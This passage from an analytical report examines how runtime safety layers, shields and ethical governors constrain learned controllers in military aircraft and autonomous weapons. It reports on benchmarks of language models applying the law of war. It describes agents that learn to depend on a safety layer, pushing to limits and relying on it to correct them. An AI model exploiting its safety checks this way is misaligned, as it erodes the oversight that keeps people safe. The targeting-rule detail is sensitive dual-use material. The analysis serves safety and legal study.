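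Kohler says the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the same of the flights leading up to them. Neither statement gives the number of automatic trips, which can happen without a pilot touching the switch. The statements would be true whether the agent had learned to fly within the limits and never caused a trip, or depended on the safety layer and caused one in every fight.

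Hefron also declined to say who won the dogfights, because the results were classified. Outsiders can judge whether the aircraft flew safely, but not how well the agents fought or whether their tactics surprised the people who trained them.

### What flight limits miss

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for dangers that can arise even when aircraft stay within their limits on speed, turning and acceleration. For example, two aircraft flying straight and level on crossing paths can stay within all these limits until they collide. The researchers analysed a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet into formation with a crewed aircraft. This task was simpler than a dogfight because the lead aircraft would fly planned manoeuvres in daylight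 and good weather, with no opponent.

The team considered what would happen if each signal between the network, the safety systems, the pilots and the ground station were wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or short. This method can reveal possible accidents in which every component works as designed.

Hobbs and colleagues found that the existing monitor checks only the aircraft's own condition, such as its speed, roll rate, angle to the airflow and structural load. It does not check the distance to another aircraft or to the edge of the test range, so the design needs a separate filter for those two dangers. They planned to build this filter from control barrier functions. The table shows how they divided the work.

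| Danger | Flight-limit monitor | Collision and geofence filter | Safety pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading the aircraft | Disconnects the network | Must keep its own corrections within the limits | Takes control after a trip |
| Hitting the lead aircraft | No check | Corrects the command | Acts as backup |
| Leaving the test range | No check | Corrects the command | Acts as backup |
| Lingering in the lead's jet wash | No check | No check | Decides whether to step in |

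The jet wash in the last row is the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. Crossing it quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or make it lose control. The team listed avoiding jet wash as a "soft" constraint, which the network would be trained to follow but no fixed layer would enforce. Another soft constraint is to stay at or below the lead's altitude when within 500 feet of it, so that the safety pilot can see the lead. Under the analysis, the engineers must tell the pilot that the filter does not enforce these constraints.

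The layers can also interfere with each other. If the filter avoids a collision by turning too sharply, it could exceed a flight limit, and the monitor would then disconnect both the network and the filter. So the filter has to act early enough to turn gently, but Hobbs and colleagues left open how much margin that requires.

The filter also relies on position reports from the lead aircraft, so a wrong report would make it keep a safe distance from the wrong place. Under the analysis, both aircraft should check that the reported values are plausible and have a contingency plan for when they are not. The crew may need to change the geofence during a flight, so the software has to check that the aircraft is far enough inside the new boundary to stay within it. This is the theoretical condition that a system must start inside its safe set.

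The analysis does not list the protections that were active in the 2023 dogfights. If the trips in those flights also covered only the aircraft's own condition, they could not have kept it 2,000 feet from its opponent. Keeping that distance would have depended on the agents' training, the pilots in both aircraft and any separate collision check.

### Spacecraft rules on small drones

Dunlap and colleagues tested a barrier-function layer on data from real sensors. Their controllers learned in simulation to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. In the laboratory, a small four-rotor drone replaced the inspecting spacecraft, and motion-capture cameras measured its position. In the experiments below, one metre in the room represented 65 metres in space.

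The layer enforced six constraints, including a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached its target. It also had to keep the centres of the two craft at least 10 m apart. Each had a radius of 5 m, so at 10 m they would be touching. To test this rule, the team used a simple controller designed to steer straight into the target. They ran both this controller and a learned one, first with simulated positions and then with measured ones.

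| Controller | Layer | Position data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to collide | On | Simulated | The simulated craft stayed 10 m away, but the drone copying it crossed the limit |
| Designed to collide | On | Measured | The simulated craft and the drone both crossed the limit, then settled around it |
| Learned | On | Simulated | The layer often cut the speed, and the craft missed some inspection points |
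| Learned | Off | Measured | The thrust fluctuated rapidly, and the craft drifted towards the laboratory wall |
| Learned | On | Measured | Much the same drift towards the wall |

In the first row's test, the layer had no data about the drone, so it could not correct the drone's small deviations. In the second, it had that data, but the drone still crossed the limit because the measurements were noisy and the drone did not move exactly as the layer's equations predicted. The layer prevented the full collision that the controller was designed to cause, but because the limit was set at the point of contact, even a small violation would have been a collision in orbit. Engineers could set the limit further out or use a barrier function that allows for disturbances, which is the remedy Dunlap and colleagues suggest.

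The drift towards the wall had a different cause. The spacecraft layer had no rule about walls, and its 1,000 m limit on distance from the target corresponded to about 15 m in the laboratory, well beyond the wall. A second safety layer, which the laboratory uses to protect its drones, had to prevent the crash.

The controllers kept working with noisy data, but the layer let the craft cross a safety limit in one of its two tests with measured positions. In the other, a different layer had to keep the drone off the wall. These results seem too weak to support Dunlap and colleagues' conclusion that the controller and layer are robust to disturbances and that minor improvements would assure safety in all scenarios.

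The learned controllers had trained without the safety layer, and the third row shows that adding one afterwards can keep a machine safe but make it worse at its job. The layer frequently slowed the craft, which then circled closer to its target and could not inspect every point. The craft also used less fuel.

### How often the layer takes over

Miller and colleagues compared how much of the time different safety layers left the untrusted controller in charge. They simulated vehicles in one, two and three dimensions, with obstacles to avoid and leaders to follow. In most scenarios, their trained switch left the untrusted controller in charge for significantly more of the time than two common designs, one that uses look-ahead simulation and one that calculates all the states the vehicle could reach.

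Any claim about safety should include this measure. Suppose two drones each fly for 100 hours without an accident, with the learned controller in charge for 95 hours on the first and 40 on the second. The second drone's record is mostly evidence about its backup. Similarly, the number of automatic safety trips on the X-62A would help to show how much of the safe flying the agents did themselves.

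Training with the safety layer switched on might reduce the interruptions, but the agent may then keep giving dangerous commands, because the layer always corrects them and the agent never experiences their results. For example, it could learn to fly at a boundary at full speed and rely on the layer to brake. If the layer failed, the agent would fly out of the permitted area.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training…* (2023), Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and colleagues examined whether agents come to depend on a safety layer. An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The team trained agents with and without safety layers, then tested them both ways. Some agents came to depend on the layer, more often with training methods that learn only from the agent's current behaviour than with methods that also reuse older experience.

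Testers can check whether the agent depends on the safety layer by running it in a simulator with the layer off. But if the agent keeps learning in the field, it could become dependent after the test, without any visible change in how the aircraft flies with the layer on.

### A fixed override in everyday service

F-16s in ordinary service have a safety layer too. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot is not avoiding it, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the dogfights, named Auto GCAS as one of the foundations for the work on agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system has saved lives.

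This is good evidence that a fixed rule can correctly overrule a controller in real operations when it matters. However, a count of lives saved does not measure the rate at which the system fails to act when it should or acts when it should not. Designers have to consider both kinds of error. Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement from the system's development that the automatic recovery must not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

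Testers can find false alarms by letting a system record its decisions without carrying them out. A 2015 flight-test project called Have Raider did this on the VISTA with a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The system logged when it would have taken over, while the human safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision.

Auto GCAS overrides human pilots, not learning software. Pilots rarely need it, typically when they have lost consciousness or lost track of the ground. A learned controller may fly close to a limit on every mission if that earns the most reward. Its safety layer would then have to intervene far more often and in a wider range of situations, some of which the designers may never have tested.

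### From manoeuvres to targets

Flights in 2026 tested learned controllers on tasks closer to those of an autonomous weapon. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown the X-62A through more than a hundred short planned trials to evade simulated missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* says that the engineers again took only hours to revise the software between flights, and that a safety crew stood ready to intervene.

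In April, an agent on the same aircraft used a real infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and fly into position to intercept it. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The change matters because noisy measurements pushed Dunlap and colleagues' drone across its limit. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but does not give the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 10%.

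A parallel project that month tested new safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. Such rules come closer to enforcing mission parameters than the old trips do. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports the test but gives no results, so the test is not yet evidence that the rules work.

Testing has also moved beyond a single research aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a converted F-16 from the operational fleet under the VENOM programme. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA expects these tests to lead eventually to teams of uncrewed combat aircraft under a human pilot's command.

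Removing the pilot would also remove part of the safety layer. On the X-62A, a safety trip ends with a person flying the aircraft, whom Hobbs and colleagues describe as the last line of safety. An uncrewed aircraft would need either a radio link that an enemy could not jam or an automatic backup that could recover from every trip and then fly on or land. Engineers can learn little from the crewed flights about how well either would work.

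Together, the flights are good evidence that fixed limits and a safety pilot can keep an aircraft safe while a learned controller flies it hard, but not that the controller is predictable. In a 2024 account, Kohler even presents the dogfights as proof that people can use "non-deterministic" AI safely, which means the flights could succeed without the agents behaving the same way each time. A commander who knows only that an aircraft will stay within its structural limits cannot predict which way it will turn or which target it will pursue.

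The tests provide even less evidence about the lawful use of force. The testers supplied the T-38 as the target, so the agent did not have to distinguish it from civilian aircraft or decide whether an attack would be lawful. The monitor that Hobbs and colleagues describe has no limits covering either task, so an aircraft could intercept an airliner without triggering the monitor.

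## Can the laws of war be written as fixed rules?

A flight limit is a number that sensors can check, such as a maximum speed or wing load, but treaties state much of the law of war in words such as "excessive" and "reasonable", which no sensor can measure. The best-known attempt to enforce that law in software is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in 2009 with US Army funding.

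### A governor for the use of force

The governor is a safety layer for attacks. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) places it between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe bounds.

Some of the lethal responses a robot could make in a situation are forbidden. If the robot's controller proposes a response that is not forbidden, the governor allows it. If the response is forbidden, the governor replaces it with either no action or an acceptable alternative, and tells the operator which rule the original response would have broken.

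Nobody could list every forbidden response in advance, so the governor tests each proposal against two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, for example an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. The robot may fire only if all of these conditions hold:

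1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies.
4. Some combination of weapon and aim point keeps the expected civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance.

The third condition is stricter than the law. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a system should need an explicit order to attack, not just permission, because an order makes it easier to trace who is responsible. Before each mission, the operator must read and accept each obligation individually.

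In one simulated mission, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers inside an area where its orders allow attacks. The soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery. The drone's controller proposes to attack every enemy it identifies, so it proposes to fire. The governor turns the sensor readings and map data into simple statements, and compares them with its prohibitions. One of these has the form:

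TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both parts are true, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the commander.

The governor reached this result only because the team had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The prohibition did not mention funerals or mourners, so it would not have applied if the same soldiers had gathered around a grave in an open field.

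The two parts of the rule also differ in reliability. Software can check whether a target is near a landmark by comparing coordinates with a map. Correctly identifying the target depends on a recogniser, which in a modern weapon is probably a learned component. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate identification will become possible, but acknowledge that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote.

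### A "guilt" score that withdraws weapons

A governor can apply its rules correctly and still mispredict the effects of a strike. The team designed a second component, the ethical adaptor, for this case. It keeps a number called "guilt", which is not a feeling and only limits the weapons the robot may use.

After each strike, the software compares the civilian harm it predicted with the harm reported by its sensors and by people on the ground. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the software raises its guilt value. Operators can also raise it by criticising the robot's actions.

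Arkin and colleagues give a worked example with an uncrewed helicopter that carries bombs, missiles and a gun. It bombs its first target after predicting no civilian harm, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor calculates:

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each death adds 1 point, underestimating the casualties by one level adds 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings by one level adds 25. The factor of 0.75 is used because the mission is of medium importance. The total is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter then attacks its next target with missiles and kills more civilians than predicted. This raises guilt to the maximum of 100, so the adaptor disables every weapon. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance, but it cannot attack again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator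 accepts responsibility for an override.

The team describes these numbers as arbitrary placeholders, but they show how many moral choices a formula like this contains. The same strike would add 77 points on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance. A single friendly casualty has infinite weight and disarms the robot at once. Guilt rises automatically only when harm exceeds the prediction, so a strike that was predicted to kill ten civilians and did so would add nothing unless a person objected.

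### Adaptation that can only tighten limits

The most useful idea in the adaptor is that it changes the robot's behaviour during a mission only by removing options, and this idea does not depend on guilt.

Let *A*₀ be the set of actions that people approved before the mission, and *A*ₜ the set still available at time *t*. If changes can only remove actions, *A*ₜ always lies inside *A*₀. So if testers have shown that no action in *A*₀ breaks a certain rule, the robot will not break that rule later, whatever it encounters and in whatever order. Its history can still affect which of the approved actions it takes.

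Arkin and colleagues allow the constraints to change only after a mission is over, and they require the software to explain each change to the operator before the next mission, which makes this a gated update. They did not want neural networks or similar methods in any of the ethical components. They also planned for reviews to turn a mission's mistakes into new prohibitions, but had not built that part.

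The guarantee covers only which actions the robot may take, not their results. A robot without its bombs might need several shots from a smaller weapon, or might fail to stop an attack on the people it was protecting. A false report of civilian deaths could disarm it needlessly. The guarantee also depends on the terms in the rules keeping their meaning, and their meaning may change if the recogniser keeps learning.

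### A few narrow prohibitions

Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, think building full legal reasoning into a weapon is too hard and too likely to introduce fatal errors. They call Arkin's approach "MaxAI" and propose "MinAI" instead. People select the target through the normal military process, and the weapon aborts the strike if it detects something protected that the planners did not expect. It checks only for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people too badly wounded to fight. They hope technology of this kind could prevent accidents such as the bombing of a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives.

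MinAI can only veto strikes, so it is another tighten-only design. If it misses a red cross, the weapon carries out a strike that people had already ordered. If it raises a false alarm, the attacker loses a shot. The main danger is that planners might check targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Scholz and Galliott point out that this would be a war crime, and that the weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols. Planners who already knew about the truck could order the strike, and the weapon would record their decision. They also discuss experiments in which altered road signs fooled image recognisers, and others in which recognisers read the same kind of sign correctly every time. They conclude that the filter is worth having either way, which seems right because a veto that sometimes fails is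 still better than none.

The filter is much less useful as the only legal check on an autonomous weapon, which finds its own targets. It could stop such a weapon from attacking a marked ambulance, but the lack of a red cross doesn't make a truck a lawful target.

### Testing the rules one by one

A no-strike area is easy to encode. Planners list the coordinates and add a margin for the blast, and the software compares coordinates. Barrier functions and shields can enforce this boundary like any other. The weak point is the list, which may omit a field hospital that opened yesterday.

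Surrender looks just as simple in the governor's published logic, which covers it with one condition. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take a prisoner. The condition is legally correct, but it doesn't specify how the software should detect surrender. People surrender by raising their hands, waving a white cloth, dropping a rifle or stopping a vehicle. A soldier dragging a wounded friend cannot raise both hands, and one with raised hands might be signalling to others. Software could easily detect an agreed beacon, but soldiers without one have the same right to surrender.

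Some targets are easier to identify as military than others. A missile flying towards a warship is almost never civilian. Whether a person may lawfully be attacked often depends on conduct, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it afterwards. A farmer who joins the fighting at noon may be protected again by one o'clock, while still wearing the same clothes and carrying the same rifle.

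Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To apply this rule, Arkin's prototype used a table that ranked targets from 1 to 5 by importance and sorted civilian harm into four levels, from none to high. The table allowed no civilian harm for a target of importance 1 and up to a high level for a target of importance 5.

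In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy was stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected aim points that would damage either building and found one that spared both, although the strike might kill the people in the taxi. The table made this choice consistent and easy to inspect, but people had made the legal judgement earlier, when they filled in the table and ranked the target. The team calls the table's values hypothetical. A ranking can also go out of date within minutes. For example, destroying a convoy that carries ammunition to a battle gives the attacker much less advantage once the battle has ended.

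A fixed ceiling on civilian harm is more promising than a fixed rule for balancing harm against military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models' targeting decisions, borrows the US military's Non-combatant Casualty Value, a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. A weapon could refuse every attack whose expected harm exceeded the threshold. An attack below it might still be unlawful if the target had little military value, so someone would still have to weigh the advantage against the harm. The ceiling also depends on an accurate prediction of harm. In the helicopter example the predicted harm was zero, so a ceiling would not have blocked the attack.

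### Why rules are harder than they look

Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy gives a more general account of the problem in *LAWS and the Law* (2022), which identifies three difficulties.

- **Different kinds of rules.** A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret, whereas "treat people with respect" covers countless situations. Laws fall anywhere between these extremes, and they may forbid, require or merely permit an action.
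- **Shifting meanings.** Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to protect civilians in operations at sea or in the air. A demanding reading of "reasonable" makes this a strict rule, and a lenient one leaves very little of it. The usual reading may differ between communities.
- **Reasoning over the whole situation.** Lawyers generally read a 1907 ban on killing "treacherously" as a ban on assassination in wartime, which nobody could tell from the sentence alone. Rules can also pull in opposite directions. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles, but in some counter-insurgency campaigns soldiers could fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons.

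Arkin accepts much of this. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he notes that ethical rules are usually abstract, have imprecise conditions, often conflict, and often leave it unclear what action they call for. He replies that robots should have to improve on human soldiers, not be perfect. As Schieman recounts, Arkin cites a US Army survey in which soldiers back from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and it would not shoot out of fear or anger. It could also avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

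This is a fair standard for deciding whether robots would reduce suffering, but there appears to be no public record of violations by autonomous weapons to compare with soldiers' conduct. Even if robots committed fewer violations than soldiers on average, that would not settle the legal question, because the law applies to each attack. The robots' violations might also occur in situations where any soldier would have held fire, and their commanders would find those violations hard to foresee.

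Schieman also considers whether a weapon trained on lawful examples could act lawfully without understanding the law. The objection is that it would learn only a close approximation of the law. It might learn that soldiers usually don't target civilians, when the rule is that they never may, and an inspector could not easily tell which it had learned.

### Law in a form that computers can read

Researchers have made the clearest progress in fields with precise rules. A survey of automated driving, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), describes how researchers have translated rules on safe following distance, overtaking and right of way into temporal logic, which engineers also use for shields. Most of these rules concern positions, speeds and times, which a car can measure.

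Legal exceptions need a different logic. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. A simplified example from the laws of war has three layers:

- *r*₁: an enemy gun is a lawful target.
- *r*₂: nobody may attack a hospital, even if there is a gun on its roof.
- *r*₃: a hospital loses its protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning.

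Given any set of facts, a program can use the ranking *r*₃ > *r*₂ > *r*₁ to determine which rule prevails. This helps with conflicts between rules, a difficulty both Schieman and Arkin raise. It doesn't help the program determine whether the enemy is firing from the hospital, or whether the attack would still be disproportionate.

Marking up legal text is also easier than reasoning with it. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that existing standards can label the parts of a rule, but none defines which obligations follow from a given set of facts. To define them, the paper uses a logic that pairs conditions with consequences and does not treat commands as true or false.

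Translating a whole body of law by hand would take a long time, so *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explores whether language models can do it. For a weapon, people would have to check every translated rule, because otherwise the weapon's limits would in effect come from a learned component.

### How well do language models apply the rules?

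Language models can read the law in its original wording, which avoids translation. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%, and the weakest averaged 81.1%. With three options per question, guessing would score about 33%. The models did well on clearly structured rules and less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

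These scores mostly measure whether a model can recognise the correct rule. One sample question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

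Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *WARBENCH*. They asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, then measured how often the recommendations obeyed the legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations did so 92.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5%. The rate for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was 31.0%, and it fell to 7.5% after the team compressed the model to save memory.

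Even 92% is low for a weapon. If each decision were independent, a system with that score would have about a 57% chance of at least one violation in ten decisions. The tests date from early 2026, and newer models may well do better. But the models that complied best run in data centres, which a weapon cannot reach if it loses its radio link. Before compression, the small models took between 27 and 31 seconds per decision, but the team's limit for urgent decisions was five seconds.

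Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27%. Most violations happened because a model failed to identify that a constraint applied, not because it identified the constraint and violated it anyway. This supports combining models with fixed rules. A no-strike list would prevent many of the attacks on protected sites, because it would block a strike on a listed hospital even if the model failed to identify the constraint, but it would not prevent disproportionate force.

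The scoring method is a particular problem for proportionality. Three military lawyers turned the principle into checklists, which three language models used to grade the answers. Those three models were also among the nine being tested. A high score therefore means that a model's answers matched a fixed version of proportionality, but the dispute is over whether the principle can be fixed. No human officers answered the same scenarios, so the results can't show whether any model meets Arkin's standard.

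### What to fix and what to leave to people

The laws of war never oblige anyone to attack, so a rule against attacking can be much broader than the law requires and still be lawful. A rule that permits attacks has to be right every time a weapon acts on it. Engineers can forbid a weapon to attack within two kilometres of a hospital without knowing exactly where the legal limit lies, but no similar margin makes it safe to attack everyone who looks like a fighter. This difference is the best guide to which rules people can fix in advance.

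| Rule | What people can fix before the mission | What needs judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Protected places | Coordinates with a wide margin | Whether a new or unlisted site is protected |
| Protected symbols | Abort if one appears unexpectedly | Whether the enemy is misusing one |
| Surrender | Abort on a few clear signals | Any less obvious sign, and whether a person is too badly hurt to fight |
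| Distinction | Narrow target types, in areas without civilians | Whether a particular person is taking part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | A ceiling on expected civilian harm | Whether the harm below the ceiling is excessive |

By definition, an autonomous weapon attacks without a person to supply the judgement in the last column. A commander can limit its use to situations where that judgement is very unlikely to be needed, such as against missiles over open sea. Otherwise the weapon needs a way to pause and refer the decision to a person, and it is no longer autonomous for those attacks.

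*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that pairs each paragraph of a mission plan with a rule that a machine can check, covering matters such as the area, period and types of target. The software can allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a named commander, and it can require several officers to approve certain attacks. If the link fails, the machine may act only within the limits set before launch. The paper's detailed example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to later work and lists testing among its open questions.

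When a weapon asks a human about a doubtful target and gets no answer, the safest default is to hold fire. Waiting does little harm if the target is a parked truck that someone can attack tomorrow. But people could die if the weapon is protecting a ship or a town from an incoming missile, which leaves no time to ask. Designers of defensive weapons therefore have more reason to rely on rules fixed in advance. Their targets are also easier to recognize, because few civilian objects move like a missile.

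## When do fixed rules fail to bound a learning system?

A defensive weapon can mistake something else for a missile, even though missiles are easier to recognise than most targets. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado met all the programmed criteria, and the soldiers who fired had followed their rules of engagement. US investigators also found that the battery's crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

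Nothing in the accounts suggests that the battery's software was learning, and people made the final decision. But the case shows that a system can follow its rules exactly and still do what the rules were meant to prevent.

A safety layer's guarantee holds only if the sensors detect whatever the rule is about, the model of the surroundings is right, and a safe action is always available. The learned software must also be unable to alter or bypass the rule, and the rule must match what its writers intended.

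### Can the sensors detect what the rule is about?

A rule such as "never attack a protected object" depends on labels, and in a modern weapon a learned recogniser probably assigns those labels. Suppose a weapon encounters 20 protected objects, such as ambulances and hospitals. When the recogniser is approved, it catches 95% of them and misses 1. Later it has drifted and catches only 80%, so it misses 4. In both cases the weapon never attacks anything labelled "protected", so it obeys the rule and its log would show perfect compliance.

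The rule no longer protects objects that the weapon fails to recognize, though the weapon won't necessarily attack them, since other software still has to classify them as targets.

The proof that a safety layer works holds no matter how the learned controller changes, but it may not hold if a recogniser that the layer relies on changes.

One repair is to add a second, independent recogniser and a rule that blocks the attack if either one labels the object "protected". The table's figures are based on the assumptions that each recogniser also wrongly labels 5% of the 980 unprotected objects "protected" and that these false alarms are independent.

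| Set-up | Protected objects missed | Unprotected objects wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One recogniser, as approved | 1 | 49 |
| One recogniser, after drift | 4 | 49 |
| Two drifted recognisers, independent errors | 0.8 on average | About 96 |
| Two drifted recognisers, with fog hiding 2 protected objects from both | 2.7 on average | About 96 |

The second recogniser nearly doubles the number of needless refusals, and much of its benefit disappears if both recognisers make the same mistakes. People and machines made the same mistake in April 2003, when Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile.

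A different kind of sensor is a better check than a second copy of the same one. The battery that shot down the Tornado had such a check, a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted challenge, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

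The missing reply also counted towards classifying the aircraft as hostile, so a fault in the check made an attack more likely. Most weapons should treat a failed check as a reason to hold fire. For a missile defence this rule would be very dangerous, because real missiles do not reply either. Waiting carries a similar risk. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed if they had delayed, but the same delay could have killed them if it had been a missile.

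Automatic guns on warships have the same weakness. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, notes that they also destroy friendly targets that match their preset criteria.

A label can also become wrong when the world changes. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the military intelligence record did not reflect changes to the site. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) attributes the strike to the United States. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) puts the reported death toll at more than 120 children and says that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

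An autonomous weapon that chose its own targets would depend on records similar to those in the Minab case, although Minab did not involve such a weapon. It could follow its no-strike list perfectly and still hit a school that nobody had added. One fix is to give every record an expiry date and forbid attacks near any site whose record has expired. People would then have to keep checking thousands of sites, and whenever they fell behind, the weapon would be barred from attacking many lawful targets. US Central Command has instead expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. That may catch more outdated records, but it also makes the list depend on another system that can be wrong.

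### Refusing to act when uncertain

A weapon could also hold fire whenever its recogniser is unsure. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for self-taxiing aircraft in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their recogniser outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. A weapon that worked this way would hold fire if the set for an object contained both "army truck" and "ambulance".

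The team used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft and a network that sorted camera images into 15 possible positions. They compared their shield with one that used only the network's best guess. Their shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At the 95% setting, the robot seldom ran out of permitted actions and completed more runs than with the simpler shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck with no permitted action, and it completed fewer runs.

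A weapon that got stuck would often just hold fire, which is much safer than an aircraft stopping on a taxiway. But the 95% figure holds only if new images resemble those the engineers used to set up the method. The experimental US Air Force recogniser in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* remained confident when most of its answers were wrong, so a rule to refuse when uncertain might not have stopped it.

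In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) measure how often a recogniser misreads each true situation, and put a range around each rate to allow for limited test data. For example, if a recogniser catches 950 of 1,000 protected objects in a test, its true detection rate is probably between about 93.5% and 96.3%. Their shield calculates the lowest probability consistent with these ranges that an action is acceptable, and blocks the action if that probability is too low.

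This design works well when the controller learns new routes, because the error rate for each situation stays the same even if the system encounters some situations more often. It works less well when the recogniser or the weather changes, because this alters the error rates. The ranges allow for small changes, but a fall from 95% to 80% would be far outside them, and the guarantee would stop holding without triggering an alarm. The full method also needs so much computation that it did not scale to the largest of the team's test problems, which had only 344 possible states.

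### Is the model of the surroundings right?

Even with perfect sensors, a shield's guarantee holds only while the surroundings match its model, as in the water-tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded system may break its rules if the model is wrong about which states can follow which. A shield of this kind can tolerate wrong probabilities for these transitions more easily than a model that leaves out a possible transition.

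Suppose an armed ground vehicle needs five seconds to stop, and its model assumes that people move at up to 2 m/s. Under that assumption, a margin of 10 metres is enough to keep it away from anyone who approaches. But a cyclist at 6 m/s covers 30 metres in five seconds, so the vehicle could obey its rule and still hit the cyclist.

Learning can also take a system into conditions where its model is no longer accurate. Engineers may have checked their equations only at the speeds the vehicle used in tests. If driving faster increases its reward, the controller may later learn to drive at speeds where the equations are inaccurate. A fixed speed limit would prevent this, but it would also block some of the improvements that learning was meant to produce.

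The usual fix is a wider margin, but this reduces the area in which the system can operate. If a drone has to stay inside a square with 10 km sides, a 1 km margin along every edge cuts the usable area from 100 to 64 square kilometres.

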